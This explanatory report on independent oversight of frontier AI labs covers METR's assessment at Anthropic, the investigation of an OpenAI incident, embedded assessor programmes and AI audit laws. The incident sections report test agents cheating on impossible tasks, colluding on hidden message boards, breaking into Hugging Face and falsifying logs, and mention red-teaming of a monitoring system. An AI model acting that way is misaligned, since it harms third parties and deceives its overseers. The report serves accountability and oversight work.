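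METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up, and it guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%. On that guess, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. If the pace rose to 1.3, AI would have added 0.24, and if it rose to 3, AI would have added 1.6. These figures do not reflect METR's considerable uncertainty about the 80%.

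METR reported that models could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested models might soon do so, and METR saw no shortage of computing power or data that would clearly stop the acceleration.

This assessment differs from an accountant's audit because METR had to get most of its evidence from Anthropic. Outsiders can't check an unreleased model's score by retesting it, as they could with a released model. Interviews can expose mistakes in such data, but they would be less useful against a company determined to mislead. There is no public sign that Anthropic was, and it isn't obvious which way it would have wanted to skew the result. Fast progress would appeal to investors in the share sale it was preparing, but its chief executive was urging the industry to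 slow down.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But METR says in its redaction statement that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The main gaps, as Bot Mutiny describes them, affect each stage of the argument.

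| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Is progress faster? | Growth in the index, with its margin of error | Key intermediate measures |
| Why is it faster? | A guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up | Estimates of progress in training methods |
| Will it get faster still? | No clear obstacle found | Details of obstacles and forecasts |

The last row is probably the most serious gap. An estimate for October could soon be out of date if AI keeps speeding up its own development, and the obstacles determine whether it does. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement"), Mowshowitz (2026) treats the lack of observed obstacles as one of METR's central findings and regrets that readers can't see more of the analysis behind it.

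Anthropic's reason deserves weight, because a competitor that learned which training methods had produced the largest gains could copy them and speed up the race that worries METR. A rival could learn from even a single number that a certain rate of improvement is possible. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding information that is merely embarrassing or commercially valuable, and only METR and the company can see what Anthropic withheld. A person with experience of these companies told Reuters that their most prized secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk. This overlap is larger in a study of how fast research is going than in a test of whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon.

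The redactions don't clearly break Amodei's promise, because METR published its key findings in its own words, but they show that the promise covered less than it might have seemed to. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, had argued in September that the distinction between an auditor's findings and the evidence behind them was important (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). The essay argues that the science of AI risk is still too young for anyone to rely on an auditor's verdict alone, because there are no settled methods and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

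A shareholder can rely on a short audit opinion partly because published standards describe what the auditor must check. There is no comparable standard for measuring AI's contribution to research, so readers need to see more of METR's working. Bot Mutiny quotes METR as accepting that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the hidden evidence was also ambiguous, so another team could have read it differently.

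METR rightly warned readers in its redaction statement for the November estimate that an important part of the case was missing. In its earlier statement on the Frontier Risk Report, METR had said that, except where noted, no redaction was important to the conclusions. Readers who compare the two statements can see that they must take more of the November estimate on trust. However, METR decides what counts as important. In the Frontier statement, it did not mention the removal of several interesting supporting details because it did not think this changed the conclusions.

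Apart from redaction, the assessment was limited because Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was meant to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It would not have changed the estimate of the speed-up, but it could have shown whether Anthropic was devoting as much computing power to safety as the public might expect. An accountant would call this a scope limitation. METR disclosed that the check was dropped, but readers can't tell what it would have found.

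### The August estimate in public and in private

METR also reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It read the public and private versions and a large amount of other internal data, so it could compare what Anthropic told the public with what Anthropic believed.

The comparison mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous abilities. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's own work plausibly explains the increase.

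Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", according to Brinsa, who reports these figures from METR's review.

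Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate of 1.97, but this figure is only 1.5% below the threshold, and estimates in this field are uncertain by far more than that. METR's later interval for the growth in test scores, for example, ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The public sentence made the threshold seem comfortably distant and omitted Anthropic's own doubt about this. Chan and Huamani quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

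METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already done so, but had not seen the unredacted assessment.

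The review of the July models appeared on 5 November, 113 days later. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic could have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. Brinsa argues that such delays become more dangerous as models help build their successors, because outsiders may not learn about a model until the company has used it to develop the next one. Continuous access lets METR see a new model earlier, but the public benefits only if METR can also publish quickly.

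### Whether METR is independent enough

Critics think METR is too close to the AI companies, too small to oversee them, and too easy for them to remove. Some of the best evidence for these complaints comes from METR's own disclosures.

One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR had a colleague without this conflict review that person's work. This was sensible, but it can't solve the wider problem that evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of people. Senior bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. That rule doesn't cover METR's staff, whose skills AI companies value more highly than most other employers do.

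People had questioned METR's independence since at least 2023, when it was still separating from the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. The foundation Open Philanthropy had recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the centre in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-chief executive at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. These ties show how closely connected the field is, but they are weak evidence of bias in 2026, because the grants went to METR's former parent and METR has since raised much more from other donors.

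METR answers the most obvious concern by taking no payment for its evaluations. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that METR does accept free access and tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for use of their models. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no single company could force it to close by refusing to co-operate.

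The money should let METR hire more people, but a team equal to two and a half full-time staff could examine only part of a large company in 11 weeks. The October team of six is bigger but must also choose its subjects carefully. METR can reduce the problem by concentrating on a few questions, as it did with research speed, but then it may miss a danger it did not think to examine.

Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is harder to solve. METR warned readers that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and laws, AI companies could dictate how outsiders examine them. A reader commenting on the summary of the Frontier Risk Report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

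Anthropic's conduct so far partly answers the concern that evaluators will hold back criticism to keep their access. METR called its evidence inadequate in May, and in August Anthropic gave it more internal data. In November, the month Anthropic planned to go public, METR wrote that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR probably would not have published that if keeping its access had been its top priority.

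METR has never told the public that Anthropic's models pose a high risk. It agreed with the company's conclusion in 2025 and again in March and May 2026, and in November it agreed that the risk from the July models had been low. It may well have been right each time, but nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

Accenture's business with Anthropic raises a different concern. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first embedded evaluator, according to Stan. Anthropic pays Accenture, and Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way. Accenture is large enough to afford losing one client's fee. But since December 2025 it has also had a partnership with Anthropic to help other companies adopt Claude, and an unfavourable finding could hurt that business.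 Congress restricted auditors' consulting work because of similar conflicts.

Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. METR comes closer to meeting these criteria than Accenture does and has more freedom to publish. Anthropic's newer evaluators may gain similar rights as they become familiar with its models, but Anthropic will decide when they are ready.

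## Outside investigators and assessors at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, whereas METR's work at Anthropic did not respond to any particular accident. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for longer assessments. It no longer insists on approving outsiders' reports, but it still decides what they may examine.

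### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that perhaps 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to attack in the required way, which the test's designers had not intended. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face.

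OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. The agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. About 95% of the agents ran on this prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

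### Six days on the premises

METR and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice in August, which made six days in all. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

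The agreement listed seven questions. The investigators could ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed. It also set the dates the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July.

The investigators could not query the prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out experiments. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't search its systems themselves. They did talk at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

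OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except for a general account of the scope and terms. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. METR marked that gap in the text and wrote in its redaction statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

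OpenAI's comments covered more than confidentiality, and METR changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response. METR was also aware that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It admits that this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but stands by its conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

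### What the investigators found

The investigators read the agents' raw reasoning and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Early accounts had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but many of them already knew that their tasks were impossible. They wanted to understand the scoring because they believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify cheats. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Better protection for the answers would not have removed their main motive.

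The agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in anyway. Their reasons included a general willingness to help other agents.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. The agents could alter the log of their own actions, much as JPMorgan's traders could misstate prices in 2012. METR argued in October that companies should protect their tools for observing AI as carefully as they protect security-critical systems.

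Extra data from a third visit changed the report substantially. On the first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. They realised only then that a term they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had directed much of the other agents' work. If they had stopped after the two planned days, they would have seen less than a quarter of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually read.

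The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them enough transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity. To defeat this check, a company would have to remove the same agents from both the transcripts and the message board. Other auditors could easily use the same method.

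### What they could not establish

| Unanswered question | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Agreed scope; no access to the prototype |
| How training led to the behaviour | Agreed scope |
| Whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern | Agreed scope and dates |
| Whether agents had altered the message archive | Agents had control of some OpenAI systems before it copied the archive |
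| Why many agents stopped at once on 12 July | Unfinished checks; some transcripts end early |
| Whether the analysis contains undetected errors | Too much material for the time |

The agreed scope limited the investigation most, and more days at OpenAI would not have changed that. METR had agreed not to examine the unauthorised message boards that agents at OpenAI had been using since May, or how the agents went on compromising the company's own systems after 13 July. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but the investigators couldn't pursue that.

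More time would have helped the investigators read the 1,300 transcripts. If these averaged 1.5 million words each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to finish. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

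GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR found no case in which the model lied about the transcripts, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Running another developer's downloadable model on OpenAI's machines might have provided a useful second reading without sending confidential files to a competitor.

### METR's requirements compared with what it got

On 28 July, a day before the agreement, METR published an account of what outside researchers need in order to investigate such incidents. Readers can use The Decoder's summary to compare these needs with the terms at OpenAI.

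| What METR asked for in July | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the prototype |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | None |
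| For deeper work, retraining without parts of the data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days, spread over less than three weeks |
| Answers on the models, their reasoning, deception and collusion | Preliminary answers to all of these |
| Answers on causes in training and on the planned remedies | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators got most of the information they needed to find out what the agents did, but almost none that would explain why training had produced agents that behaved this way. The Decoder notes that METR also saw a use for narrower first investigations, which could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report did well by that standard, since it appeared about six weeks after the attack. But a narrower investigation is a poor substitute for a full one if no full one follows.

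OpenAI examined the causes itself, with help from advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. It published its report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI had not disclosed everything. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking that report's claims. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but relies mostly on OpenAI to explain why its safeguards failed and whether its repairs will work.

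### From approval to redaction

OpenAI had much more power over outside evaluators a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. The contracts classed the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential, so an evaluator could need permission even to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. OpenAI said that it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. Several evaluators did publish reports, but readers could not tell what had been left out.

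On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published principles for their work. The principles include giving the company time to fix problems before evaluators make them public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI announced the new programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, but the report as a whole does not need its approval. This is a real concession, because assessors can now publish an unfavourable conclusion even if OpenAI disagrees with it.

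Whether a delay is justified depends on the finding. Security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, so that attackers can't use it first. The same reasoning applies to a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, but much less to a finding that training has made a model more deceptive. Publishing that conclusion gives attackers little they can use, and people who rely on the model have reason to want to know immediately.

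### The four assessors

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, saved training versions, training data and records, flagged behaviour, some staff | Two reports |
| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent publication, subject to redaction |
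| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | One report, without results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Model internals | Findings as work progresses; main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model's work is scored, and the model can learn to take shortcuts. METR chooses what to look for within the selected run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

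An independent search of this kind can also suggest how much the monitors miss. Suppose they flag 40 episodes of misconduct, METR finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. METR has found 24 of the monitors' 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all episodes, there are about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, which leaves about four that nobody has found. The true number is probably higher, because episodes that are hard for the monitors to detect may also be hard for METR to detect.

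Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its findings.

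Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, the only consequence would be that Apollo could disclose the refusal in its report. Managers give a similar assurance when they sign a letter to their company's auditor, but if they refuse, the auditor can't issue a clean opinion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the agreements. The non-profit takes no fee for the six-week pilot, which was due to start in early December, and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI approves the individual staff members involved, whereas a bank can't choose its examiners. Transluce may request more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish its requests, any refusals and how they affected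 its conclusions.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype behind the July attack was such a model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another one, the full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not hear about it. OpenAI might reasonably want to hide an unreleased model's capabilities from competitors, but it can evidently separate those from misconduct, since it allowed METR to publish a detailed account of the prototype's misconduct in August.

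Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety during training. It may well make the models safer without the public learning much about them. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining shows some independence, but it would still be awkward for Goodfire to publish a critical report on a company that might become its owner.

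### The dispute over access

In September, Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out its conditions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by 4 December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training". That scope would make it hard to test Apollo's claim about internal use, even with good access to the training records. The EconoTimes report is short and second-hand, and doesn't include a reply from OpenAI.

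Other critics had compared the programme with Altman's promise as soon as it appeared. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem that managers want kept quiet is unlikely to accept that condition. By comparison, METR's team at Anthropic has wide access to internal tools.

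OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it intends to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and subjects, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's promise.

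OpenAI's position on publication is therefore easier to defend than its position on access. It doesn't approve the assessors' reports, but it has less need to, because it can keep a sensitive subject out of a report by leaving it out of the agreement or refusing a request for data. Transluce's promise to publish refusals limits this power, and a similar promise would be worth adding to every agreement.

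### After an incident or all year round

An investigation starts with a known event, so investigators know roughly which records to read. They can establish a sequence of actions, compare the company's records with the victim's, and correct a mistaken account of the motive. Public attention may also make the company more willing to help. OpenAI kept adding data in August when METR pointed out gaps, although the original agreement had provided for only two days.

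METR's main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board, which makes it hard to say how common the behaviour is. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have been 4% of them. The investigators couldn't compare these agents with those that hadn't used the board, some of which may have cheated in other ways or never tried to cheat. An investigation also depends on somebody noticing an incident, and it begins after the harm is done.

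Continuing assessment can fill some of these gaps. An assessor with all the transcripts from a training run can measure how often misconduct occurs and see whether it becomes more frequent. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The message boards had existed since May, so an assessor reading transcripts in June could have found them weeks before the attack.

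Discovering the agents' activity might not have been enough to stop it. On 4 July the activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff began to investigate the next day. The company paused some tests, closed one route the agents had used, wiped the message board, and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents set up a new board a day later. OpenAI already had a warning, so an assessor could have added a better understanding of it, or enough standing to keep the tests from restarting. None of the published terms gives an assessor the power to stop a test.

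The current agreements could also miss a similar case, because a continuing assessor has to choose where to look without knowing what will go wrong. Transluce is reviewing alignment tests, while the July attack happened during a test of hacking ability. METR would see such a case only if the agents came from the selected training run.

Assessors can reduce that problem by deliberately attacking safeguards, which lets them find weaknesses without waiting for an accident or relying on misconduct to appear in the chosen records. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research finished a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. Such an exercise can show that a monitor fails against a particular method, but assessors still need records of ordinary use to learn how often real agents would use that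 method.

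## What AI laws let auditors see and make companies publish

The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI see what their contracts allow. Legislators have begun to set some of these terms by law, but so far they have given access mainly to governments. When they require companies to publish information, they usually let the companies decide what to remove first.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Private auditor's legal right of access | What the company must publish |
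|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Powers to inspect general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 | None, unless the European Commission appoints the auditor | Summary of training data |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Yes, for the yearly auditor and approved researchers | Risk assessment and audit report |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | None | Safety framework; report on each new model |
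| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably none | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yes | The same, plus an audit report |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Yes | The same, plus assessments of the largest developers |

A safety framework is a company's own set of rules for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models.

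### Europe's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to have. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission may ask for access through an API or by other technical means, "including source code". The article doesn't list weights or activations, but its wording is probably broad enough to cover them. The Commission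 can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, so a private auditor could get deep access, but only when working on the Commission's behalf.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The Commission got these powers about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The powers might not help much in a similar case, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype.

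Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges officials and their experts to protect trade secrets and to request only the data they strictly need. It has exceptions, including one for disclosures of wrongdoing that EU trade-secret law already permits. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish its evaluations. The public gets the developer's summary of the training data. European officials, much like American bank examiners, can therefore see a great deal but publish little of it.

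The Commission also endorses a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. Most leading developers signed its chapter on safety, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. CCIA, a technology trade group, overstated developers' freedom under the Code when it argued against compulsory audits in New York partly on the grounds that the Code lets them choose internal assessments instead.

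After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators follow responsible disclosure rules. Those rules can't let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk. This limit is clearer than OpenAI's right to "ask for a delay", but the company still chooses which evaluators get access.

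The AI Office receives a full safety report on each such model. The company publishes a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information and details whose release would weaken its safeguards. Only the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report.

### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives private auditors more access than the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it applies to an AI model only as part of such a service. Each company must pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditor all relevant data, admit the auditor to its premises and answer questions. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the subjects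 of the audit in the previous 12 months.

The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. An auditor who couldn't examine something must explain why in the report, much as an accountant explains a scope limitation.

The company sends the report to the Commission and a national regulator, and publishes it within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential information from the public version, along with anything that would create security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. The regulators still get the complete report with the reasons for each removal, so they can check whether the company hid a bad result by calling it a trade secret. The Act doesn't entitle the public to see those reasons.

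University researchers can also apply to a national regulator for a platform's unpublished data if they are studying systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A platform can object that the data would expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides. A separate rule lets researchers use data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to this public data.

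### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish information instead of requiring inspections. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework. For each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can meet this last requirement by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

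Under SB 53, a developer may remove from its published documents whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. No official routinely compares the published version with the full text. The attorney general could demand the full text in an investigation, but would first need reason to suspect a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect some whistleblowers, which makes tips more likely.

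Companies report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can do so too, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). SB 53 defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
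- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that it didn't trigger mandatory reporting. They are clearly right about the first three kinds of incident, but the fourth is more debatable, because some of the agents falsified log entries and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A prosecutor would still have to show that the falsification materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) sets out OpenAI's proposal for a simpler rule, which would require companies to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached without permission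 during development or testing.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, including its rules on published documents. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law.

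RAISE probably does not require an audit, since SB 53 does not either, but accounts differ. The Springfield Business Journal reports that RAISE requires a single audit, when a developer becomes large enough to be covered. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois's audit requirement the only one in any American AI law, which implies that RAISE has none. DLA Piper's claim is too broad, though, because New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

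### A private auditor's right of access in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law goes significantly further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

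Illinois law requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer can impose security and confidentiality rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that a summary of the findings and a redacted audit report go to the public, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 30 days.

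An auditor in Illinois can see whether a company's redactions hide anything important, while nobody in California is routinely required to check. However, the Illinois auditor judges only whether the company substantially complied with its obligations, and the company writes its own safety framework. If a company promises only one weak test for biological weapons in its framework, it can keep that promise by running the test.

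Only the Illinois attorney general can sue under the act, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of a year's sales, so embarrassing findings in a published report might worry it more.

Other states are preparing for audits without requiring them. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813, which the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations. The same day he signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system would work.

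### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into three tiers. The tiers would take into account developers' revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Outside check |
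|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Yearly audit of whether it follows its framework |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

The yearly audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor gets timely access to records, systems and staff, but the company can restrict note-taking and copying or make the auditor read documents on its premises.

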